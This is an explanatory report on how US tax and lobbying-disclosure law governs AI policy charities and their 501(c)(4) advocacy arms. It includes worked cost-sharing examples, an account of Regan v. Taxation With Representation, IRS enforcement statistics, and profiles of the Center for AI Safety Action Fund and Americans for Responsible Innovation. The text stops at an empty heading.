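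The subsequent-use rule does not apply to direct lobbying. If the lobbying arm takes the charity's report to every Senate office, the rule does not make the cost of the research a lobbying expense. The charity itself can also take the report to a lobbying meeting and count only the cost of the meeting as lobbying.

### Six cases from an analyst's week

A hypothetical analyst works at an AI policy charity that has made the 501(h) election. The charity supports a pending Senate bill to license frontier models.

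| What the analyst does | Is it lobbying? | Deciding rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publishes a full and fair report on licensing that endorses the bill | No | Nonpartisan analysis exception |
| Reissues the report with a line telling readers to urge their senators to vote for the bill | Yes, grassroots | A direct call to action forfeits the exception |
| Testifies on the bill at the committee's written invitation | No | Technical advice exception |
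| Comments on a standards agency's draft rules for testing models | No | An agency is not a legislative body |
| Drafts amendments with a Senate aide to strengthen the bill | Yes, direct | The analyst gives a legislative employee a view on specific legislation |
| Writes a newspaper op-ed saying that Congress should pass the bill | No | Grassroots lobbying requires a call to action |

If the line in the reissued report said only that the Senate should vote for the bill, it would express a view, which the exception permits. If it told readers to urge their senators to vote for the bill, it would be a direct call to action, and the charity would have to count more than the cost of printing that sentence as lobbying. When a lobbying message goes mainly to people who aren't members of the charity, the cost of everything in it on the same specific subject counts, which would include nearly all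 of a report on licensing.

The testimony would be direct lobbying if the analyst had volunteered it. Even wide news coverage of the hearing would not make the testimony grassroots lobbying.

Analysts are most likely to be surprised that drafting with the aide can count as lobbying, since they may see it as lending expertise. The technical advice exception doesn't apply, because the request came from one senator's office and not from the committee. The work might not count as lobbying if the analyst only explained what a clause would do, without taking a view on it, but that would be hard to keep up while proposing changes to strengthen a bill the charity supports.

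The op-ed could count as lobbying if the analyst changed its content or sent it to Senate staff. Naming the undecided senators would add an indirect call to action, and few op-eds are full and fair enough to qualify for the nonpartisan analysis exception. Emailing it to Senate aides would probably be direct lobbying, which doesn't require a call to action. It would not become direct lobbying just because a senator read it as a newspaper subscriber.

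### Nonpartisan does not mean neutral

The Brennan Center (2025), a legal institute at New York University, describes itself as nonpartisan and, in the next sentence, as an advocacy group "in the courts, legislatures, and the halls of Congress". These descriptions are compatible under tax law, which treats a study as nonpartisan if it gives readers enough of the facts to disagree with it, even if its author strongly hopes to persuade them. Pielke's issue advocate, who tries to narrow the choices to one, can therefore meet this test with every publication.

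Whether a report is lobbying when it first appears depends little on who paid for it or whether the charity chose the subject because its advocacy arm already had a bill. The charity's purpose matters mainly if someone later attaches a call to action, and even then a wide enough distribution settles the question in the charity's favor.

Trustworthy work can also legally count as lobbying. The law treats an analyst's accurate, candid advice to an aide on how to fix a bill as lobbying, but not a slanted op-ed about the same bill. A charity can make a lobbying document count as research again by deleting the sentence that tells readers to call their senators, though this gives the aide no new reason to believe the rest.

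## How do a charity and its advocacy arm work together legally?

When a charity has reached its lobbying limit, its advocacy arm can keep lobbying on the same bill, with the same staff and even the same directors. The two must be separate organizations, and the arm must pay its full share of any shared costs. Federal tax law places few other limits on how closely they can work together.

### The case behind the arrangement

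The legal basis for this freedom is the Supreme Court's decision in *Regan v. Taxation With Representation of Washington* (1983). The group that lost the case, Taxation With Representation, had two predecessors, a charity that published a journal and went to court over tax policy and a 501(c)(4) group that lobbied for the same goals. The IRS apparently had no complaint about either, but it objected when their leaders tried to combine all the work, including substantial lobbying, in a single new charity.

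Besides its free speech claim, the group argued that the limit on lobbying was unfair because veterans' organizations could lobby freely and still receive deductible gifts. An appeals court accepted only the argument about veterans, and the Supreme Court unanimously rejected both. Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that a tax exemption is much like a cash grant equal to the tax an organization would have owed, and that a deduction is like a grant of part of each gift. Congress did not have to make such grants for lobbying. It could also be more generous to veterans, whom the country had long compensated for their service, as long as it wasn't trying to suppress particular ideas.

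In a footnote to the opinion, the justices wrote that, as far as they could tell, the IRS required only that the two organizations incorporate separately and keep records showing that deductible gifts did not pay for lobbying. They therefore dismissed the fear of some of the group's supporters that the IRS would make such pairs unworkable.

Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for himself and two colleagues, thought the result depended on that footnote. He argued that the limit on lobbying would be unconstitutional on its own, because a charity that lobbies too much loses its tax exemption and its ability to receive tax-deductible gifts for all its work, not just the lobbying. Blackmun accepted the rule because a charity can express its views through a 501(c)(4) affiliate and keep its tax benefits for the rest of its work.

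On this view, the government may require a charity and its advocacy arm to incorporate separately and keep adequate records, but little else. It may not limit the charity's control over the arm's lobbying, because a speaker who must stay silent gains nothing if someone he doesn't control may speak for him. It also may not stop the arm from lobbying explicitly on the charity's behalf.

Blackmun's constitutional argument depends on the charity being able to speak through its arm, which fits badly with the hope that the arm will protect the charity's reputation for neutrality. An analyst at the charity who assures a skeptical aide that the arm's campaign has nothing to do with her is claiming nearly the opposite, though the law does allow the two organizations to be as separate as she says.

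Only three justices signed the concurrence, but later majorities adopted its approach in 1984 and 1991, according to Lloyd Hitoshi Mayer's *Nonprofit Corporations & Politics* (2024). Justice Antonin Scalia disagreed in a 2013 dissent that Justice Clarence Thomas joined, calling the availability of an affiliate "entirely nonessential" to the 1983 decision.

### What must be separate and what may be shared

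The IRS has turned the Court's footnote into slightly more detailed conditions. According to Thomas and Kindell, in *Affiliations Among Political, Lobbying and Educational Organizations*, a training text for the agency's staff, the IRS will treat an arm's activities as the arm's own if:

- the arm is a separately organized body
- it keeps its own records and bank accounts
- the pair divides the time of any shared directors, officers or employees according to the work they do for each organization
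- the pair reasonably divides the cost of other shared goods, services and facilities

These conditions apply an old rule of tax law that treats a corporation as separate from its creator unless it is a sham or someone's agent. An advocacy arm that actually lobbies for social welfare is not a sham. It would count as the charity's agent only if it unambiguously acted as one, for instance by doing business in the charity's name and for the charity's account.

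Courts have accepted a great deal of overlap between a charity and its sister organization. The Center on Corporate Responsibility, a charity, had a taxable sister organization with a similar name and goals. The sister organization took part in shareholder disputes that the IRS considered improper for a charity. All four of its directors sat on the charity's 16-member board, and the two organizations shared an office and some staff. In 1973 a federal court upheld the charity's tax exemption anyway, noting that the IRS had already allowed the American Civil Liberties Union and its affiliated charity to have identical directors and officers.

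Much of the separation is paperwork. Alliance for Justice advises each board to hold its own meetings and keep its own minutes, even if the members are the same people. In an example from its guide, one board adjourns before the directors who also serve on the other board begin a second meeting. Each organization also needs its own taxpayer number, tax return and nonprofit postal permit.

The charity and its advocacy arm may have similar names, but the names should be distinguishable and preferably have different initials. Because mailing lists are worth money, the arm generally has to rent the charity's supporter list at the market price or trade a list of equal value for it, although the charity can lend it free for purely educational work.

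A charity and its advocacy arm can share an office, equipment and employees. All of the arm's staff can be on the charity's payroll, which avoids issuing second paychecks and may save payroll tax. The arm then has to reimburse the charity, normally under a cost-sharing agreement, which is a contract that divides their shared costs.

### One analyst, two organizations

Suppose a charity employs an analyst at $120,000 a year, plus $30,000 in benefits. She spends 70% of her time working for the charity and 30% for its advocacy arm. The charity has five program staff, who each work 2,000 hours a year, and it spends $300,000 a year on overhead such as rent, insurance and accounting.

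The analyst records her hours for each organization, and the two split her salary and benefits in proportion to those hours. Under the model agreement in the Alliance for Justice guide, the arm's share of overhead equals its share of all program staff hours. If the analyst is the only one of the five who works for the arm, that share is 600 hours out of 10,000, or 6%, and the arm owes $18,000 for overhead.

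| Annual cost of the analyst | Total | Charity's share | Arm's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Salary | $120,000 | $84,000 | $36,000 |
| Benefits | $30,000 | $21,000 | $9,000 |
| Overhead | $60,000 | $42,000 | $18,000 |
| Total | $210,000 | $147,000 | $63,000 |

The charity therefore charges the arm an average of $5,250 a month. The 30% is also an average. In a month when a committee takes up the arm's bill, the analyst might log half her hours to the arm, and that month's invoice should be larger. If she takes a train to Washington for the arm, the arm pays the whole fare.

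Under the model agreement, each invoice lists the staff involved, their time, and its cost. The advocacy arm has 30 days to pay, and after 60 days the charity may charge interest. The two organizations review the division of costs every year and keep the records for at least seven years. If the IRS later decides that the arm paid too little, the arm owes the charity the difference and any penalties. When in doubt, the arm should overpay, because a charity may freely accept money from its arm but may not subsidize it.

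The 70/30 split divides the analyst's time between organizations, not between research and lobbying. She might spend part of her charity time briefing a Senate office in favor of a bill, and the charity would have to count that against its lobbying limit. She might spend some of her time for the advocacy arm on research. Her timesheet therefore has to record what she did as well as which organization she did it for. The guide's sample timesheet has separate codes for education, direct lobbying, grassroots lobbying and election work.

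### When the arm pays too little

If the arm pays only 10% of the analyst's cost, or $21,000, while she still gives it 30% of her time, the charity has in effect given the arm $42,000.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), a charity that has made the 501(h) election must count an unrestricted gift to its advocacy arm as its own lobbying, up to the amount the arm spent on lobbying. The gift counts first as grassroots lobbying, up to the amount the arm spent on grassroots lobbying, and only then as direct lobbying. For example, if a charity gives $42,000 to an arm that spent $30,000 on grassroots lobbying and $200,000 on direct lobbying that year, the charity must count $30,000 of the gift as grassroots lobbying and $12,000 as direct lobbying.

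This order is harsh because the grassroots limit is so low. A charity that spends $1 million a year has a grassroots limit of $43,750, and the unpaid bill uses up more than two-thirds of it, even if the analyst did no work on the grassroots campaign.

In one example from the federal tax regulations, a charity lends an executive to a 501(c)(4) group for several weeks, free of charge, to help write appeals asking voters to contact Congress. The charity must count the executive's full salary and benefits for those weeks as grassroots lobbying, along with the cost of his office space and clerical help.

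Neither charity in these examples would automatically lose its exemption. The subsidy counts against the charity's lobbying allowance, and the charity faces penalties only if it exceeds that allowance. A charity under the substantial part test has no fixed allowance, so it has more reason to make sure the arm pays in full.

### Grants from the charity to the arm

A charity may also give money to its advocacy arm, most safely through a controlled grant, which does not count as lobbying. The charity has to limit the grant to a specific project that serves the charity's nonlobbying purposes, and keep records showing that the arm spent the money on that project. For example, a charity could pay its arm to study the cost of safety testing for AI models and hold a conference on the results. The grant should not cover the arm's fundraising or general overhead.

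An electing charity may pay for its advocacy arm's lobbying as long as it counts the grant against its own lobbying limit, so tax-deductible gifts can legally fund the arm's lobbying. A charity with a $400,000 limit that does no lobbying itself could give the arm the full $400,000 for direct lobbying.

When a charity gives its advocacy arm a grant for lobbying, the wording of the grant affects how much the charity must count as grassroots lobbying. Alliance for Justice gives the example of a $25,000 grant for both direct and grassroots lobbying. If the agreement caps grassroots lobbying at $5,000 and requires proof that the arm respected the cap, the charity counts $5,000 as grassroots and $20,000 as direct. Without those terms, it has to count the whole $25,000 as grassroots.

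A charity can lend money to its advocacy arm, but it should charge a market rate of interest, set a definite term and take collateral. If the arm has few assets, the collateral might be its membership list. The arm can give the charity as much money as it likes without these precautions, for any purpose a charity may pursue.

### Several charities around one arm

Section 56.4911-7 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets out when one organization controls another closely enough for two charities to share a single lobbying allowance. Usually, the controlling organization's representatives hold a majority of the other's board seats, or enough seats to block a decision on legislation. Its directors, officers and executives count as its representatives. An organization with less than 15% of the seats does not have control through the board. An organization can also have control if another's governing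 documents require it to follow the first organization's positions, even if that power has never been used. But a charity that chooses to adopt someone else's positions remains independent.

An advocacy arm is never part of a group of charities that share a lobbying limit, but it can cause such a group to form. If a 501(c)(4) organization controls two charities and one of them has made the 501(h) election, the two charities share a limit. Suppose each charity spends $1 million a year. Under separate limits they could spend $350,000 on lobbying ($175,000 each), but under a shared limit they may spend only $250,000 in total.

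If a group of affiliated charities as a whole fails the four-year spending test, every charity in it that has made the election loses its exemption, according to the statutory text on Counsel Stack. A careful research charity could therefore lose its exemption because of lobbying by a sister charity that it does not run.

### Paying for election work

An advocacy arm's election work must remain secondary. No rule sets a percentage, but Alliance for Justice suggests that a cautious group keep election spending below 30 to 40% of its budget. Since the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision in 2010, an arm has been able to pay for advertisements urging people to vote for or against a federal candidate, as long as it doesn't coordinate them with a candidate or party. Although it can't give money directly to a federal candidate, it can give to a super PAC, a political committee that may raise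 and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates.

An advocacy arm can also set up its own political committee, partly for tax reasons. If the arm spends its own money on elections, it owes tax on that spending or on its investment income, whichever is less. An arm with $20,000 in investment income that spent $500,000 on elections would owe tax on only $20,000, and it could usually avoid that tax by working through a separate political fund.

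A charity can't set up a committee to support candidates, but its advocacy arm can, which adds a third organization to the group. Mayer gives the example of Americans for Prosperity, a conservative network with a charity, a 501(c)(4) group and a super PAC that spent $69 million in the 2022 election cycle. The charity's money must never pay for the committee's election work. In one case, the IRS found that a charity had broken the ban on campaigning by lending money to a related organization that did some campaign work. The charity had taken no steps to prevent the loan from being used for politics, and the interest rate it charged did not affect the finding.

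The boards should also overlap less if the arm does election work. Alliance for Justice sees little risk in the same people running both organizations if the arm only lobbies, but its guide advises that some of the charity's directors, and ideally most, should not serve on the arm's board once the arm supports candidates. Sharing a website also becomes dangerous. In 2009, the IRS found that a charity had engaged in prohibited political activity because its website hosted its arm's pages, which included endorsements of candidates.

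The charity's leaders keep their own political rights. Thomas and Kindell explain that leaders may start a political committee as private individuals, provided they do not use the charity's money, staff time, name or letterhead.

### Is it worth it for a small group?

Creating an advocacy arm is fairly easy. The founders usually incorporate it, write bylaws, elect officers, open a bank account and notify the IRS within 60 days. They may be able to copy the charity's bylaws. Raising money is harder, since private foundations rarely support 501(c)(4) groups and individual donors get no tax deduction.

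The work then continues every year, with a second set of board meetings, minutes, accounts and tax returns, plus timesheets and invoices for shared staff. One less obvious complication is that a charity's employees can generally qualify for a federal program that forgives student loans, while a 501(c)(4) group's employees generally cannot. This gives the two organizations a good reason to put shared staff on the charity's payroll, though doing so requires more invoices between them.

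For the five-person charity described above, the arm's share of the analyst's time costs $63,000 a year. Even if she spent all of that time on direct lobbying, the charity could legally have paid for it from its own $175,000 lobbying allowance. If running the arm cost $25,000 a year in legal advice, bookkeeping and filings, that would add about 40% to the cost of her work.

An advocacy arm makes more sense for a group that expects to lobby heavily for years. Alliance for Justice, which generally encourages charities to do more advocacy, says a new organization may not be worthwhile for a single lobbying campaign. A small research group that only wants to look neutral would take on a real administrative burden for a benefit the tax rules were not designed to provide.

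### Should the law look past the separate corporations?

Election law treats cooperation differently. If an outside group plans an advertisement with a candidate's campaign, the group's spending on it generally counts as a contribution to the candidate, even though the candidate has no legal control over the group. Without this rule, donors could easily evade contribution limits by paying the campaign's bills themselves.

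Tax law has no such rule for pairs. A charity and its arm can discuss which bill to support, when the charity will publish its research and when the arm will start its campaign, and the arm's lobbying still won't count as the charity's. (The subsequent-use rule can turn the cost of a report into a lobbying expense, but wide publication usually prevents that.)

Mayer argues that whether this is a loophole depends on why Congress limited lobbying by charities. If the only purpose was to keep tax-deductible donations from paying for lobbying, separate accounts are enough. But some members of Congress may have thought that lobbying was incompatible with being a charity. Some scholars defend a version of that view, arguing for instance that political work distracts a charity's managers from its mission. If they are right, it makes little sense to let a charity work closely with a lobbying group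 that shares its directors and name. A charity could run an educational campaign that made the public more receptive to its advocacy arm's lobbying, and the law would treat the two efforts as unrelated.

This is a real possibility for a policy research charity, because a main reason to pair one with an advocacy arm is often to produce evidence the arm can use.

Mayer considers a reform that would attribute an advocacy arm's political activity to any charity closely affiliated with it, which would leave few charities with any reason to keep a separate arm. For example, if a charity had a $400,000 lobbying allowance and its arm spent $2 million on lobbying, the charity would be at five times its limit.

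Mayer doesn't say Congress should do this. He thinks it would take a clear showing that lobbying is inconsistent with charitable work, which the record of the 1934 debate does not provide, and a Supreme Court willing to abandon Blackmun's view. In 2023, the House tax-writing committee asked the public for information on the relationships between charities and 501(c)(4) groups, and held a hearing that December.

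### Who decides what the research says?

Almost every rule described so far concerns money. The IRS's conditions for a charity and its advocacy arm cover organization, records, staff time and shared costs. They don't cover who chooses the charity's research topics, reads drafts or can block a report's publication. Alliance for Justice acknowledges there are "few clear rules" on how separate the two organizations' programs must be. It sees minimal risk in the two lobbying or educating the public together, because a charity may do both itself.

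The same executive director could therefore choose a bill for the arm to support and commission the charity's study of it. She could ask the analyst to drop a finding that would hurt the arm's campaign. She would still meet all four of the IRS's conditions if she recorded her hours correctly and the arm paid its invoices. A slanted study might fail the test for nonpartisan analysis, but the charity would then only have to check whether the study counted as lobbying.

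A charity can lose its tax exemption if it operates to a substantial degree for someone else's private benefit. In 1989 the Tax Court denied charity status to a school for campaign workers that had grown out of a Republican training program. All of its money came from a Republican trust, and nearly all of the graduates it placed in campaigns worked for Republicans. But as Thomas and Kindell read the case, control by party operatives alone would not have been enough to deny the school charity status. A think tank that publishes real research is very different from that school, even if its advocacy arm influences what it studies.

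In election law, rules can separate people as well as money. An organization that shares a consultant with a campaign can protect itself with a firewall, a written policy that keeps the campaign's plans from reaching the people who produce the organization's advertisements. A research charity could adopt a similar policy, for instance by letting analysts publish without approval from anyone who works on legislation for the advocacy arm. But tax law doesn't require such a policy, and the charity's timesheets and invoices wouldn't show whether it had one.

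## Who checks the separation, and what can outsiders see?

Outsiders normally can't see the timesheets and invoices used to keep a charity's money separate from its advocacy arm's. They can read each organization's annual tax return and lobbying reports, which contain a good deal of information about spending and staff but very little about donors. The IRS can demand the rest, but it examines few organizations each year.

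### The annual return

Most charities and 501(c)(4) groups file Form 990 every year, and anyone can read it. It covers income, spending, directors, the best-paid staff and the largest contractors. For a charity paired with a 501(c)(4), the two most useful attachments are Schedule C, which covers lobbying and election work, and Schedule R, which covers related organizations.

Schedule C shows more about a charity's lobbying than about lobbying by its 501(c)(4) arm. According to the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule C (Form 990)* (2025), only charities complete the part that gives lobbying totals. A 501(c)(4) group completes a lobbying part only if it receives membership dues or similar payments. An arm funded by donations can therefore spend millions on lobbying without reporting a total on this schedule, while its charity must report spending of even $10,000. The arm must still report its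 election spending and name each political organization it pays, such as a super PAC.

An organization lists its related organizations on Schedule R and reports its larger dealings with them, such as grants, loans and shared staff. Whether two organizations count as related depends mainly on control, such as when one can appoint most of the other's directors or the same people control both. A charity and an arm with mostly different directors might not meet that definition. Schedule R would then show no link between them, so the pairs with the most independent boards may be the hardest to identify from their tax returns.

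Siviq, a website that republishes nonprofits' tax data, has the 2024 return of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy arm of the Center for Responsible Innovation. ARI raised $5.2 million and spent $2.6 million. It spent $1,361,479 on its largest program, "advocacy and lobbying", and $542,431 on policy research. It paid $467,500 to two outside lobbying firms. Accountants audited its books separately from any other organization's.

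At the end of the year, ARI owed the Center for Responsible Innovation $110,283. A debt like this would be expected if the two shared costs, but the balance sheet doesn't give the reason for it or show whether ARI was paying its full share.

### One lobbying report, line by line

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, organizations that employ lobbyists and spend more than a modest threshold must report to Congress every quarter. Americans for Responsible Innovation filed this report for the third quarter of 2024:

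| Line | Entry | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Registrant and client | Americans for Responsible Innovation, for both | ARI was lobbying on its own behalf |
| Period | July 1 to September 30, 2024 | ARI filed on October 17 |
| Expenses | $230,000 | An estimate, to the nearest $10,000 |
| Method | A | ARI used the Act's definition of lobbying, not a tax definition |
| Issues | Computer industry, science and technology, budget | Standard codes, each with a short description |
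| Lobbyists | Douglass Calidas and Satya Thallam | The staff who lobbied on all three issues |
| Bodies contacted | House and Senate | ARI reported no lobbying of agencies or the White House |
| Foreign entities | None | No foreign organization with a reportable stake in the lobbying |
| Affiliated organizations | None | No other organization that both helped to pay for the lobbying and helped to run it |

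Lobbyists must also disclose their earlier senior government jobs. Calidas had been chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar and chief counsel to Senator Joe Manchin. Thallam had been a senior counselor at the White House budget office and chief economist of the Senate's homeland security committee. Readers can therefore see that both had worked in the Senate, but not which offices they visited as lobbyists.

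The descriptions of the issues are vague. Under two of the three codes, ARI wrote only that it had lobbied on the responsible governance of AI and other emerging technologies. The third entry is more specific and refers to AI in the 2025 spending bills for the Commerce and Justice Departments and related agencies. ARI didn't have to disclose what it wanted from those bills and didn't do so in the report.

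ARI would have to list its sister charity on the last line only if the charity contributed money to the lobbying and took an active part in planning or supervising it. ARI left that line blank, which is consistent with the charity staying out of ARI's lobbying, but this is ARI's own account and nothing else in the report confirms it.

Outside lobbying firms file their own reports. Neil Hill Global Strategies, for example, filed a separate registration listing ARI as its client. An organization's own total should include what it pays such firms, so anyone who adds the firms' reports to the client's will count the same money twice.

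### Why the figures don't match

If ARI had reported $230,000 in every quarter of 2024, its total for the year would have been $920,000, about a third less than the amount on its tax return for its advocacy and lobbying program. Both figures could still be right, because ARI defines that program itself and includes building relationships with policymakers in Congress and the executive branch, some of which wouldn't count as lobbying under the Act.

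The two figures can differ even when both are meant to measure lobbying, because a charity that lobbies the federal government must use two definitions, one from tax law and one from the Lobbying Disclosure Act, that Political Law Briefing calls "very different". Unlike tax law, the Act leaves out state legislation and appeals to the public, but counts contacts with senior executive officials about rules and policies.

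Suppose an electing charity spends $180,000 in a year on four activities:

| Activity | Cost | Lobbying on the tax return | Lobbying under the Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meeting Senate aides to support a bill | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Advertisements asking voters to call their senators | $50,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
| Meeting California legislators about a state bill | $30,000 | $30,000 | $0 |
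| Pressing the commerce secretary to change an export rule | $40,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| Total | $180,000 | $140,000 | $100,000 |

The charity could also report $140,000 in both places. *A Taxing Choice* (1996), a guide to the then-new Act by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that electing charities may use the tax definition in their lobbying reports. Two charities that do identical work can therefore report different amounts, so a reader has to check the method line before comparing the figures.

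Neither document reveals much about individual analysts. An organization generally has to name an employee as a lobbyist only if she makes more than one lobbying contact and spends at least a fifth of her time on lobbying over three months. An analyst who spent a tenth of her time urging Senate aides to support a bill would generally not have to be named, even if her name was on the charity's study of that bill.

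### Donors' names

The biggest gap in the public record is donors' names. A charity must send the IRS a list of its large donors each year, on Schedule B of its return. According to Young America's Foundation's *Verified Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit against this rule, a typical public charity must list donors who give at least $5,000 and more than 2% of the year's contributions. A charity that raised $5 million would list only donors who gave more than $100,000. Public charities may remove donors' names from the copy they show the public, but private foundations may not.

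An advocacy arm's donors have even more privacy. Since 2020, the IRS has not required 501(c)(4) groups to send it their donors' names, although it can ask for them during an examination.

Readers can identify some funders from the tax returns of private foundations, which list the grants they make. These returns don't reveal a wealthy individual who gives directly to an advocacy arm. Outsiders often can't check whether the same person is paying for a charity's study of a bill and for its advocacy arm's campaign to pass it.

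Young America's Foundation, a conservative charity that works with students, sued the IRS in July 2026 to end the reporting of donors' names. It argues that the rule violates the First Amendment right to associate privately. In 2021 the Supreme Court required government demands for donor lists to be narrowly tailored to an important interest, and the charity says the IRS rule is not. Its best evidence is a 2020 IRS statement that the agency could get enough information from the rest of the return and ask for names when it needed them. The charity also argues that the IRS can't keep the lists safe. Charles Littlejohn, an IRS contractor, stole many tax records, including some of the charity's, which it believes contained information about its donors. Law360's *IRS Donor Reporting Rule Violates 1st Amendment, Court Told* reports that a privacy group has also argued against the rule in federal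 court in Washington.

Another court, a federal appeals court, has since upheld the rule, ruling on November 25, 2026 against the Buckeye Institute, a libertarian-leaning think tank in Ohio that had brought a similar case. The judges were split (Beihl, 2026, *In Free Speech v. Dark Money Disclosure Case About Large Nonprofit Donors*). The majority treated the donor list as a condition of the tax benefits that charities receive. Citing the Supreme Court's 1983 decision on lobbying, it added that the institute could exercise its rights through an affiliate. Brunson (2026), in *The Buckeye Institute and Donor Disclosure*, thinks the result is probably correct but doubts that the government may restrict an organization's rights just because an affiliate could exercise them.

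The ruling doesn't bind the court in Washington, which could still side with Young America's Foundation. That would keep donors' names from the IRS, but the public can't see those names either way.

### How often the IRS looks

The IRS examined 889 returns in the main Form 990 series in the 2025 fiscal year. Exempt organizations filed about 1.5 million annual returns and notices that year, so it examined roughly one for every 1,700 filed. (The complaint from Young America's Foundation gives a much higher rate, but only because it compares these examinations with the total number of examinations, not with the number of returns.)

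The IRS examined a third more of these returns in 2025 than in 2024, but about 14% fewer than in 2023. The law firm Fox Rothschild called the 2025 increase "shocking", though its *Rhetoric Aside, Audits of Tax-Exempt Organizations Skyrocketed in FY25* (2026) also shows that examinations fell by 23% in 2023 and 35% in 2024.

Organizations very rarely lose their exemption as a result. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, known as TIGTA, publishes the figures in TIGTA's *Statistical Trends of the Tax Exempt and Government Entities Division* (2026):

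| Fiscal year | Exemptions revoked after an examination | Exemptions revoked automatically |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 94 | 35,868 |
| 2022 | 53 | 57,922 |
| 2023 | 141 | 59,378 |
| 2024 | 87 | 66,267 |
| 2025 | 44 | 56,932 |

An organization automatically loses its tax exemption if it fails to file a return for three years in a row. In 2025, examinations led to only 44 revocations, while automatic revocation was almost 1,300 times as common. TIGTA does not break down the 44 by cause, but probably far fewer were for lobbying, since an examiner can revoke an exemption for many other reasons.

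These numbers don't prove that charities obey the lobbying rules. Most charities lobby so little that they are unlikely to break them, but the IRS would also miss many violations when it examines so few charities. The IRS has less capacity to find violations now. Its division for exempt organizations, retirement plans and government bodies lost 723 employees, about 32% of its workforce, in the year after January 2025. The division's compliance checks, which are lighter reviews of specific items on a return, fell by 65% between 2021 and 2025, and it planned to assign the unfinished ones to four people.

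A charity still has good reason to keep its accounts in order, because an IRS examination can be expensive even if the charity wins, and losing its tax exemption could be ruinous. But in an ordinary year, the two organizations' lawyers, auditors and funders are much more likely than the IRS to notice that the lobbying arm has underpaid the charity.

### Scrutiny from Congress

Politicians have shown more interest in nonprofits than the IRS's figures suggest, though mostly not in AI safety groups. In February 2024 the House Oversight Committee, under its Republican chairman James Comer, wrote to the IRS that it might be failing to enforce the law against activist groups that lobbied. The inquiry was still going in June 2026, when Comer asked a charity called State Democracy Defenders Fund for documents, according to the committee's *Comer Continues to Investigate Violations of Political Lobbying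 Restrictions* (2026). Despite the title, the request focused on whether the charity had served private financial interests, for instance in its work on a media merger. The announcement does not name any AI safety group.

The House Ways and Means Committee, which writes tax law, has concentrated on foreign money. At a hearing on February 10, 2026, Republicans discussed how to stop foreign groups from using nonprofits to interfere in American politics, according to EY's *Ways and Means holds nonprofit hearing* (2026). Members of both parties were interested in redesigning Form 990. If a new form revealed more about affiliated groups, it could matter more to pairs than anything else at the hearing.

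The committee's chairman, Jason Smith, later brought AI into the inquiry. NOTUS's *Republicans Are Investigating Anti-Data-Center Nonprofits Over Their China Ties* reports his claim that Chinese money is behind protests against data centers, and his call for the Treasury to revoke the tax exemptions of the nonprofits involved. The organizations he had singled out were two news sites and an activist group that had received money from Neville Roy Singham, an American former technology executive living in Shanghai. None is an AI safety group. Critics replied that people oppose data centers because of their effect on communities and electricity bills.

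Lance Gooden and five other House Republicans made a similar complaint to the Justice Department in a letter of July 21, 2026 (Office of Rep. Gooden, 2026). They asked it to investigate foreign-linked groups that were trying to influence AI policy, naming Singham's network and a socialist party but no AI safety group. But they also asked more broadly whether any organization that lobbies or campaigns on AI infrastructure or export controls should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which covers people who do political work on behalf of foreign interests. AI safety groups often work on export controls, so one with foreign funding could attract attention under that wording.

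Senator Ted Cruz had raised the same law in a 2024 request to the Justice Department. That request did name an AI governance group, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization based in Britain. Cruz was concerned about foreign influence, not how a charity divides its work with an American advocacy arm. AI safety groups have faced more direct pressure from outside Congress, including subpoenas from OpenAI and press investigations.

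Democrats have worried more about the IRS punishing the administration's opponents. Representatives Lloyd Doggett and Terri Sewell sent the agency sixteen questions in April 2026. Doggett and Sewell (2026) had received no answers when they wrote again on September 1. In the meantime, the New York Post had reported that Treasury officials were preparing audits and revocations against foundations, civil rights groups and advocacy organizations. The two Democrats pointed out that federal law makes it a crime for the president, the Treasury secretary or their staff to ask the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer. Their letter doesn't mention AI safety groups either. But if the Post's report was accurate, an organization's politics could matter more than its bookkeeping in deciding whether the IRS examines it.

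Democrats won the House in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Comer and Smith will then lose their chairmanships, and the new majority will be able to subpoena the answers that the IRS has not given. The Justice Department can still act on Gooden's letter.

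## Which AI governance groups use separate arms?

The two best documented pairs in American AI safety are the Center for AI Safety with its Action Fund, and the Center for Responsible Innovation (CRI) with Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). Each pair keeps lobbying out of the charity, but the lobbying group also does research.

Most other AI safety groups operate as a single organization. Some lobby and have no research charity. Others are charities that publish research or campaign under their own names. Allies of the AI industry also use 501(c)(4) groups, but the best-known ones are attached to super PACs and consulting firms.

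### The Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund

The Center for AI Safety is a San Francisco charity founded in 2022. It became widely known in 2023 for a one-sentence statement, signed by many leading AI researchers and executives, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That same year it added a separate group, the Action Fund, which registered to lobby Congress in September.

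The Action Fund grew quickly. Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund*, a profile drawn from tax filings, lists two employees and $139,139 in spending for 2023. In 2024, according to Siviq, the fund raised $3.6 million and spent $2.4 million, about 17 times its 2023 spending. It also sponsored SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, that year.

Anyone who meets an Action Fund lobbyist can see the link to the charity, because the arm simply adds "Action Fund" to the charity's name. Its website is also part of the charity's. Sharing a site would be legally dangerous if the arm endorsed candidates there, but the Action Fund's home page discusses only policy.

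Even so, the two organizations present themselves differently. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says its purpose is to maintain American leadership in AI and protect against national security threats. The first policy priority it lists is chip manufacturing. It mentions reducing "global-scale risk" only in its appeal to donors, further down the same page. Lobbying groups normally talk to senators about what senators already care about. Having a second organization is useful here for a reason that has little to do with tax, since the charity's researchers can keep writing about extinction while the arm's lobbyists talk about chips.

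Cause IQ's profile lists AI safety and policy research among the Action Fund's programs, along with lobbying, workshops and conferences. The charity and the Action Fund also share at least one funder. *Center for AI Safety (CAIS)*, an entry in Longterm Wiki's online database about AI risk, records that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $289,000 for the charity and $772,000 for the Action Fund in 2025.

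### The Center for Responsible Innovation and ARI

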